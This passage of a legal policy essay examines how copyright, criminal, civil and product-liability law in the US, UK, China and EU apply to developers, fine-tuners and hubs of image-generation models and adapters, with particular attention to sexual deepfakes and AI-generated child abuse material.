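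In November 2025 the judge accepted that an AI model can in principle be an "article", according to the law firm CMS, but rejected the rest of Getty's argument. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes the central finding, that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" and never did. The developers had copied photographs while making the model, but that did not make the model itself an infringing copy.

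The judgment leaves room for a case based on memorisation. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its works, so the judge did not have to decide how much a model memorises. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that a Munich court did consider memorisation in a case against Suno, a music generator. The court found that Suno's model contained copies of the disputed songs because people could extract them. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original recording. The two courts disagree in principle, but they also had different evidence.

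Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge explained in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that no court had considered the question before and that reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. The Court of Appeal took up the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. It does not appear to have published a decision by early December.

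Getty did win a small part of the case that may matter more for sexual deepfakes. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with Getty's or iStock's watermark, which in limited circumstances infringed Getty's trade marks. The judge held Stability AI responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because the company ultimately controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*. A deepfake victim could similarly argue that a developer is responsible for nudity its model generates because of the training data it chose. The argument is weaker if someone else later modified the model to generate nudity.

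The judge also refused to attach a formal warning of punishment to the order, partly because all versions of the relevant models "have now been retired". Other people still have copies, though Stability AI itself may have retired the models.

### The Ultraman adapter

The London and San Francisco cases concern base models, but courts in Hangzhou, China, have ruled on an adapter trained on pictures of Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese science fiction series. A Shanghai company with exclusive rights to the character sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, whose website offered other developers' open-source base models and let users train adapters for them. *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* (Lou, 2025) describes how users uploaded the pictures, trained the adapter and published it for others to use.

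In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable only for contributory infringement. The users had supplied the pictures and decided what to publish, and no evidence showed that the platform had joined them in providing the infringing works. The platform did not necessarily have to check uploads in advance, and was liable only if it was at fault for the particular infringement. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* summarises the court's announcement.

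The court thought the platform should have foreseen what people would do with an Ultraman adapter. The platform earned money from memberships and rewarded users for publishing models. Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures and adapters appeared on the home page under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The court also considered that an Ultraman adapter reliably draws Ultraman, whereas the output of an ordinary image generator is hard to predict.

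The platform's reaction to the lawsuit also counted against it. It had stated in its user agreement that it would not review uploads, but once sued, it blocked the material and began checking for intellectual property, which the court took as proof that it could have acted earlier. The platform said it had a complaints procedure, but Hogan Lovells report that the evidence did not clearly show one in an obvious place on the site. The court concluded that the platform should have known about the infringement, which is easier to prove than actual knowledge.

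The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and adapters and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of the sum requested. The claimant had also wanted the platform to suspend related training services and block the character's name, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. The court refused to order wider deletion. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) says the court declined to order the deletion of training data because it considered using the data fair use.

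A higher court upheld the judgment in December 2024. However, only the claimant had appealed, and only to add a finding of unfair competition, so the appeal did not test the reasoning on contributory infringement.

Nobody sued the developers of the base models, but the Hangzhou court compared them with the platform. In its view, an open-source developer provides a general foundation, while the platform had adapted the model for particular uses, dealt directly with the public and profited from the results. The court treated this as a reason to expect more of the platform, which suggests that a Chinese court would expect less of an original developer.

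Other Chinese rulings show how much depends on a platform's conduct. In November 2025, a Shanghai court held a user directly liable for training and publishing an adapter of Medusa, a character from a Chinese fantasy series, but cleared the platform, which had set up a complaints procedure, removed the adapters promptly and updated its screening (*A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*). In an earlier Ultraman case, a Guangzhou court held a different platform directly liable because its own system had generated the pictures on request (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, in *Intellectual Property 2026*).

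### The cartoon cat in three countries

The table gives the probable position of each party if the fan trained and published the cat adapter in that country.

| Party | United States | England | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Directly liable, unless the copying was fair use | Directly liable for copying the pictures | Directly liable |
| Hub | Liable if it encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it | Liable if it authorised infringement, and perhaps if the adapter is itself an infringing copy | Liable if it should have known and did too little |
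| Stability AI, for the adapter | Liable only if it encouraged infringement | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, though no court has decided |

The hub's liability varies most by country. If the hub puts the cat adapter on its home page and ignores the studio's complaints, a Chinese court would probably find it at fault. After *Cox*, an American court would need evidence that the hub meant to promote infringement. A home page that recommends adapters of famous characters might provide that evidence, but ignoring complaints would not be enough.

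In England, the studio could argue that the adapter is an infringing copy even if the base model is not. The Art Nouveau adapter Hugging Face's engineers trained had 4.67 million values, or about 9 megabytes at two bytes each. If an adapter of that size were trained on thirty pictures, it would have room for about 300 kilobytes per picture, enough for a good JPEG, whereas Stable Diffusion has room for four bytes per picture. A judge looking for stored copies would therefore be more likely to find them in the adapter than in the base model, although this capacity does not prove that the adapter stores any.

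Stability AI is the party least likely to be liable for the adapter in all three countries. English law also forbids authorising someone else's infringement, but in *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988) the House of Lords cleared a company that sold twin-deck tape recorders, because it had enabled buyers to copy without granting them the right to do so. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model could make the same argument. If SDXL could already draw the cat without the adapter, the studio would do better to sue over Stability AI's own training of the model.

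### From cartoon characters to real people

The Hangzhou court's reasoning fits a hub that hosts likeness adapters well. Before Civitai banned these adapters in 2025, it sold the currency that users paid each other for them, ran a leaderboard for their makers and flagged the files in its own records. An adapter trained on one woman draws her as reliably as the Ultraman adapter draws Ultraman. A court applying the same test could easily have found that Civitai should have known how people might use the adapters.

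But part of that test depends on fame. A moderator can recognise Ultraman at a glance but not a private woman, and the name of an adapter trained on her may not identify her. If hubs had to act only on obvious cases, celebrities would be better protected than schoolgirls. A rule requiring uploaders to prove consent would avoid this, because the moderator would not need to know who the woman is.

Copyright rarely helps the victim. It usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman whose colleague photographed her on holiday has no rights in the picture. If she took it herself, she can demand its removal or sue those who copied it, but she has no claim against the developer of a model that never contained it. Other laws protect a person's face and voice. The Beijing Internet Court, for example, treated an AI copy of a voice actor's voice as a violation of personality rights, according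 to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025).

The dispute over whether weights contain copies also matters little for most intimate deepfakes, since a model can generate a fake nude of a woman whose photos were not in its training data. It could matter for CSAM in training data. If a court extended the Munich court's reasoning to criminal law, a model from which someone could recover an abuse image might count as containing that image, and possessing the model file might be a crime. Under the High Court's reasoning in *Getty*, a model that doesn't store the image would not be a copy of it.

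Stability AI will probably cite *Cox* in the Tennessee case, but the comparison has limits. In *Sony*, the Supreme Court was reluctant to give copyright owners control over a useful machine. Negligence and design defect claims, by contrast, don't require proof that a company intended harm, and a product's lawful uses don't excuse a defect that its maker could reasonably have avoided.

The two kinds of harm also call for different precautions. A studio can tolerate fan art, license the character or collect damages later, so removing an adapter after a complaint often protects the studio well enough. The Shanghai platform avoided liability this way. Removal comes too late for a girl whose classmates have already seen the picture, so she has more reason than a studio to want the developer to act before releasing the model.

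## The UK offence of making or adapting an image generator for child abuse images

To try to stop abuse images before they spread, the UK Parliament has made it illegal to make or adapt a model to generate them, whether or not anyone has used the model. Such models had been legal even though AI-generated abuse videos were not. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models depicting 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

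Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the new offence for England and Wales, with near-identical versions for Scotland and Northern Ireland. It is unclear whether section 72 is in force yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some provisions took effect on 29 June. Section 72 needs a separate order from a minister, and the official text still marked it as "prospective" in August. Other parts have started since, including new pornography offences on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government To Ban Porn Showing Choking and Depicting Incest Starting November* (2026). The offence will not cover making a model before it starts, but anyone who still has such a file on that day will possess it illegally.

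### What the offence covers

Section 72 makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating CSAM or facilitating its creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can apply to a whole model, an adapter or a website. The word "facilitating" helps bring adapters within the offence, since they cannot create anything on their own.

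The definition of CSAM includes photographs, realistic fakes and some drawings. Scotland's version leaves out the drawings, so someone with an adapter that produces only such drawings could commit the offence in England but not in Scotland.

The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine or both. A person who possesses or supplies an illegal model has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. This would protect someone who downloaded a batch of adapters with meaningless names and never opened the abusive one. Another defence protects people who received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

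Neither defence is available for making or adapting, but a person probably can't commit the offence by accident. The words "for use" suggest a purpose, and English courts presume that a serious crime requires a guilty state of mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded it. However, section 72 does not specify what the maker must have known or intended, and no court has yet had to decide.

If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains that, under another part of the Act, a company is guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The offence applies to British nationals and companies overseas, so a British company cannot avoid it by training its model abroad.

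### The adapter maker, the app maker and the hub

Someone who trains an adapter on abuse images, intending to generate more, is plainly guilty, even if they never share it or make a picture with it. Guilt is harder to establish when an adapter is trained on thirty ordinary photographs of one child. A parent might make one for birthday cards and an offender might make one to combine with a pornographic model, and the two files could be almost identical. Prosecutors would need other evidence of purpose, such as messages, saved prompts or the other models on the computer.

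The app maker's liability also depends on purpose. An undressing app that its maker designed or advertised for use on pictures of children is itself illegal. If the maker meant it for pictures of adults and some users upload photographs of children, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone made it for CSAM. They could still use the separate offence for tools that make fake intimate images, which is easier to prove.

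A model hub that stores an abusive model for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes or disables the file once it knows. This protection does not apply if the user is acting under the hub's authority or control. The Act does not define "promptly" or require hubs to inspect uploads.

This treats a hub more leniently than an individual who passes on the same file, because the hub keeps its protection until it knows about the file, even if it has cause to suspect. A hub that never checks its files will rarely know, so the rule gives it a reason not to look. English courts can treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors find that difficult to prove. If Parliament required hubs to act on reasonable suspicion, they would have more reason to read the captions stored inside adapter files.

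The protection also covers only storage. If Hugging Face's Spaces or Civitai's online generator let users run an abusive model, prosecutors could argue that the hub had supplied a service, not just stored a file. The hub would then have to prove that it had no cause for suspicion. A related offence in the Act, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers anyone who runs or moderates an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. The official text of that offence was also marked "prospective" in August.

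### Why a general base model seems to fall outside

The phrase "made or adapted for use" appears to leave the developer of a general base model outside the offence, because it concerns what a thing is for rather than everything it can do. For example, Stability AI's SDXL could probably produce CSAM with enough fine-tuning, but Stability AI did not make it for that purpose.

Parliament used similar words in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon partly as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury". Courts treat a flick knife as an offensive weapon in itself but not a kitchen knife, although both can kill. The 1953 Act also covers an ordinary article that its carrier intends to use as a weapon. Section 72 has no equivalent, so someone who downloads an unmodified base model, planning to make CSAM with it, does not commit this offence by possessing the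 file but does if they adapt the model for that purpose. Making the images is a separate crime.

Parliament could have written a wider offence, like the one in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A similar rule for image generators would have put Runway at risk of prosecution for continuing to offer Stable Diffusion 1.5 after reports that offenders favoured its derivatives.

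The government promised in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That is too sweeping. The offence covers making as well as adapting, so a company that trained a model from scratch to produce CSAM would be guilty, and a factsheet does not bind a court. Several facts could bring an original developer within section 72:

- It deliberately trained the model on abuse images to improve its ability to produce them. The abuse images in LAION-5B would not be enough, because there is no evidence that Stable Diffusion's developers chose them.
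- It tuned or advertised a version for sexual pictures of minors, including drawn ones that meet the legal definition.
- It offered someone else's abusive derivative through its own website when it had cause to suspect what the file was.

Failing to filter pornography or to test a model before release is not on this list. A developer could therefore be as careless as the Tennessee plaintiffs say Stability AI was without committing the offence. That limit is defensible for a crime that carries five years in prison, but it leaves section 72 giving careless developers little reason to take more care.

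### A stricter test for fake intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, comes closer to covering an ordinary base model. It makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The offence applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the developer was making or supplying the thing for that use, so the developer's stated intention is not decisive.

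The accused then has a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the generator to make such images without consent. For most general base models, a case would probably fail before that point, since a reasonable person would not regard a model such as SDXL as an undressing tool. A developer that promoted a model for realistic nudity and for editing photographs of real people would be less safe, and would have to explain in a criminal court why it had not filtered its data or tested the model under hostile fine-tuning. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police non-statutory guidance on the offence.

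### Permission to test

Until now, a successful test of whether a model could produce CSAM was a crime. The employee who ran it would have made an illegal image, and the company would have possessed it. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Lord Hanson (2025), writing as a Home Office minister, said that the law blocked companies from testing or exposed them to "significant legal risk", which left them unable to check whether their safeguards worked.

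The Act allows a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. An earlier version of the bill covered only child sexual abuse material, but in November 2025 the government widened the power to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming.

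Testers could examine whether a model can produce illegal material, or whether someone has made or adapted it for that purpose. Testing for the second would let an authorised hub safely carry out the last step of Qiu and colleagues' method, which is generating pictures from a suspicious adapter.

The power lets a minister make regulations, authorise a particular company to test, and attach conditions or fees. Developers are not entitled to permission, and they do not have to seek it or run tests. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but the government does not appear to have made any regulations by early December. Without them, a developer that runs such a test faces the same legal risk as before. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

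To find out how easily others could modify an open-weight model to cause harm, a tester has to fine-tune a copy to do so, which could itself count as adapting the model. Regulations can provide a defence only for listed offences, which include section 72 but not section 99. Someone who fine-tuned a model to undress adults, only as a test, would therefore have to rely on the "reasonable steps" defence, for example by keeping the altered copy offline. A minister can add section 99 to the list and should do so before authorising such tests.

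The legal risk of testing never fully excused releasing an untested model. A developer could always lawfully check whether its model could generate adult nudity and, separately, whether it could generate images of children. A model that can do both is dangerous for the reason Stability AI's chief executive gave in 2022. Authorised testing would add direct evidence, particularly about whether a safeguard stops the model from combining the two.

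### Minnesota's law on "nudify" tools

Minnesota took a different approach in May 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who "owns or controls" a website, program or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture with it, which means adding a realistic intimate body part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. It also bans advertising such tools. The law is civil, so violating it carries no prison sentence, but it doesn't require proof that anyone designed the tool for abuse.

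| | UK, section 72 | UK, section 99 | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CSAM | Fake intimate images | Realistic nudified images of identifiable people |
| Who can be liable | Makers, adapters, possessors, suppliers | Makers, adapters, suppliers | Owners and controllers of the tool, advertisers |
| Main test | Someone made or adapted it for this use | A reasonable person would think it was for this use | Users can nudify with it |
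| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, plus damages |
| Status | Not in force in August 2026, unclear since | In force | On hold during an appeal |

Penalties add up with each unlawful use, so a hundred such uses of an app could bring up to $50 million in penalties. Victims can also sue for up to three times their losses and for punitive damages.

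It is uncertain whether the law applies to a developer that published its weights. The developer let people download the model, but it may not "control" a copy on somebody else's computer, and its copyright in the weights is uncertain. The law also exempts tools that require a user's "technical skill", defined as substantial individual skill and judgment in directing the output. Stability AI could argue that undressing someone in an image with the base model alone takes such skill. A victim could reply that typing a request is easy, even if installing the software is difficult. Hubs could also invoke Section 230, whose protections the law leaves intact.

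xAI's lawsuit concerns a service that the company runs itself, so it may not answer these questions. To support its free speech objection, the company put satirical pictures of Donald Trump in scant clothing in its filing, as MPR News (2026) reports. The objection has some force. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so a realistic picture of a politician in swimming trunks could count. The law also makes no exception for consent, and would forbid a tool that let an adult undress their own photograph.

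In August, the US Justice Department backed xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The trial judge still refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*).

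The federal appeals court's order of 2 October blocks the law only while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Minnesota's legislators could answer much of xAI's objection by adding an exception for consent and shortening the list of body parts, without changing which companies the law covers.

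## SB 1047 and the EU rules: when a modifier takes over the developer's duties

The British offences depend on what someone made or adapted a model for, whereas laws aimed at the most powerful AI models are usually based on how much computing went into training. California's SB 1047, which never became law, and the EU's AI Act both use a compute threshold to decide when a modifier takes over the original developer's duties. Hardly anyone who trains an adapter comes near either threshold.

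### SB 1047 and its derivatives

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered "critical harms", such as a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon. It did not cover intimate deepfakes or CSAM, but few bills have addressed derivative models so directly.

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047) applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) at a cost of over $100 million. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time was below the threshold, having taken about 3.8×10^25 operations to train.

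Under *SB 1047*, the developer of a covered model also had duties for "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below a set limit. The developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An early draft of the bill, which the California State Senate analysed, counted a dangerous ability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. OpenAI later applied the same principle when it tested gpt-oss.

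SB 1047 treated a fine-tuner as the developer if it used at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model. The fine-tuned model then counted as a covered model itself, and the fine-tuner took on all of a developer's duties. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, the bill was designed to leave the original developer responsible, so that someone would answer for every version.

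Open-weight developers and their allies disliked this, and Meta opposed the bill. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected in *Fortune* that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that a required "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on models that might disappear. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications and leave general-purpose technology alone.

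Amendments to SB 1047 addressed some of this criticism. In the final bill, the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, and developers had to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety. The bill also excluded harms that the developer's actions had neither caused nor materially enabled. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, campaigners for the bill replied that a developer could still open-source a covered model after testing it and reasonably assessing its dangers.

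Li's point about foresight was still fair, since an open-weight developer has to make its judgement before release. Reasonable care doesn't require perfect foresight, but a cautious company might keep its weights private because it couldn't tell what a court would consider reasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism was right about intimate deepfakes. A later California bill on advanced AI was milder. A State Assembly committee analysis noted that the later bill did not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

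### What the EU asks of a provider

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", usually the organisation that develops the model and first offers it on the EU market. Uploading a model to a hub counts as offering it, and the developer who uploads it is the provider, not the hub. These rules cover general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. As a first test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest counting a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

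Since August 2025, a provider has had to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give app makers the information they need to build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of its training data.

Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, though private copies would remain.

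The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. Image generators normally fall far below this threshold, so the Act's model rules mostly require paperwork from their developers. The training data summary comes closest to addressing abuse images, because the Commission's template covers what the provider did to keep illegal content out of the data.

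Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties on the list unless their model poses systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and their licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model without paying. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence for its Flux "dev" model does not qualify, nor does Stability AI's newer licence, which requires larger businesses to pay. A developer that bans intimate deepfakes does not necessarily lose the exemption, since the European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights.

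The exemption is based on the assumption that openness makes a model easy to understand, which is only partly true. Anyone can inspect a published model's weights, but the weights don't list the training pictures or show how strictly the developer filtered them, as the history of SDXL shows. The Commission recognises this problem for training data, which is why open-source providers must still provide the summary.

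The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show regulators that they comply in some other way. The code's safety chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. This is a demanding standard for open weights because no published defence has reliably met it. The code's security measures stop applying once a developer publishes the weights, since theft is no longer a risk.

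Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Sexual deepfakes are not among them, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

### One third of the original computing

The AI Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses. As an indicator, the Commission uses a threshold for the computing used in the modification, set at one third of that used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

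For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computing C from the number of weights P and the number of tokens D in the training text:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters roughly the same, so a modifier crosses the threshold only by training on about a third as much data as the original developer did.

Suppose a company trains a model with 12 billion weights using 3×10^24 operations. The threshold for a modifier is then 10^24. Someone trains an adapter for it on 50 million tokens, roughly the text of 400 novels:

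6 × 12,000,000,000 × 50,000,000 = 3.6×10^18

This is about 1/280,000 of the threshold. Even this figure overstates the computing used to train the adapter, because LoRA training can skip some of the calculations. At the rate the Commission assumes in one of its examples, a single high-end chip would finish the adapter in about two hours but would need 64 years to reach the threshold.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For a model without systemic risk, that is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22. The threshold in the example would then be 30 times lower, though the adapter would still be some 9,000 times below it. Oddly, this means that a developer that keeps its training figures secret makes it easier for modifiers to become providers.

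A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the safety duties for the modified model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

The rule gives businesses certainty and spares thousands of small firms from documenting harmless customisation. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to the danger. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways of improving finished models with little computing, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing needed for the original training, and a likeness adapter needs even less.

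In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If the organisation does not become a provider, nobody has to assess the new model's risks, because the original developer may not know that it exists. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a short assessment of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider by crossing the threshold or by creating a major new risk.

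Their test, unlike the Commission's, would cover an adapter trained to undress women. But it would achieve little in that case unless lawmakers also changed the duties, because the adapter's maker would only have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the pornography used for training. A hobbyist who gives the adapter away might not have to do even that, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

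SB 1047 was meant to leave the original developer with duties for small derivatives. In the EU, the original developer of an ordinary image model answers for the model it released, and generally nobody has a provider's duties for the adapter.

### Whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 would count

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out before the AI Act, but it is a useful test of what the rules cover. Its model card reports 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. The guidelines allow developers to estimate computing from such figures by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually used. With the speed and share that the Commission assumes for this type of chip, 300 trillion operations a second and 50%, the calculation is:

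150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3×10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 8.1×10^22

That is about a fifth below the 10^23 threshold. The estimate assumes the chips ran at 50% of their top speed, and at 62% the model would have crossed the threshold. One of the Commission's examples, an image generator trained using 200,000 hours on the same chips, comes out at almost exactly 10^23. The example matches the model card for Stable Diffusion 2.

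Counting the operations directly gives a much lower figure. Version 1.5 and the versions it was built on trained for about 1.3 million steps at full resolution. Each step used 2,048 images, for a total of 2.7 billion including repeats. Assuming roughly 2 trillion operations per image, based on the size of the network, training took about 5×10^21 operations. That would mean the chips ran far below half speed and the model used about one-twentieth of the threshold.

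Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore probably would not count as a general-purpose model. A regulator could still argue that it should, because the threshold is only an indicator and the model can generate images of almost anything. An earlier draft of the guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, and the estimate from chip hours is eight times that. The Commission raised the threshold after concluding that the smaller models it had used as examples were non-commercial research projects.

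The answer matters less to victims than one might expect. If the model did count, its provider would need a copyright policy and a data summary, and perhaps the other documents. None of this would have obliged anyone to filter out pornography or test the model under hostile fine-tuning.

### The ban on undressing tools

The EU has since dealt with sexual deepfakes separately. In June, members of the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, along with measures to simplify the AI Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December. It forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,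 whichever is higher.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps lets general image generators stay on the market if their providers have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Unlike Minnesota's law, the EU ban makes an exception for consent.

The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. A model becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. An undressing website is clearly a system, and so is a Hugging Face Space that edits photographs in the browser. A file of weights on a hub probably isn't. Stability AI or Black Forest Labs would have to build safeguards into any image generator they run themselves, but could probably still publish weights without ones that survive fine-tuning.

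The ban does little to restrict someone who runs a model at home, because the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. That person would answer under criminal or civil law instead.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Victims in the EU can seek compensation under national civil law and the EU's shared strict product liability rules, but not under the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends the product liability rules to software and will cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and the first Flux models came out too early to be covered, but an app launched after that date is covered even if it runs on one of them.

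Each member state has to write the directive into national law by the same day. If a country is late, a victim there cannot rely on the directive against a company, because EU law allows that only against the state. Judges would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

#### Software and components

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it online. Much of the American argument over whether a download can be a product therefore doesn't arise under the directive. Its preamble names AI systems as an example but excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer could argue that weights alone are information, as Stability AI probably will in the Tennessee case. That argument looks weaker under the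 directive because its definition of a component includes intangible items.

The maker of a finished product is liable for defects in it, including those that come from a component it built in. The component's maker is also liable if a defect in the component made the product defective. An undressing app's owner and the base model's developer could therefore both be liable for a flaw in the model. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design.

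The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes weights for research would normally be exempt. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers probably would not be, since the directive also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. If an app maker builds the university's model into a commercial product, the app maker alone is liable for the model's defects.

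#### Substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes its manufacturer. The new manufacturer is not liable for defects in parts the modification didn't affect. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee;
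- it creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

A pornographic fine-tune of a general image model easily meets the second condition. The first is harder to meet, because any competent risk assessment after 2022 would foresee such a fine-tune. A modifier could then argue that the change was not substantial, which would leave the original developer as the only manufacturer of the model. Courts could avoid that result for a commercial adapter by treating it as a product with its own manufacturer.

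Hacker and Holweg want one test for both laws, so that whoever becomes a provider under the AI Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive. This would work neatly with the broader test they propose, but with the Commission's threshold, hardly any fine-tuner would become the manufacturer of the modified model. Courts don't have to accept that outcome, since the Commission's guidelines state that they do not apply to liability law.

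The phrase "outside the original manufacturer's control" may also be a problem for open-weight developers. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and open licences expressly permit modification. According to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a third party's component merely by making its use technically possible, but written permission goes further. A clause forbidding intimate deepfakes could therefore help a developer in Europe by showing that the developer did not consent to that kind of modification.

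#### What the victim has to prove

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier than before. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, and a victim could argue that the new ban on undressing tools is such a rule.

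If a victim faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume whichever of these she shows to be likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. They would help someone who cannot tell which model made an image, but she would still have to identify a company to sue.

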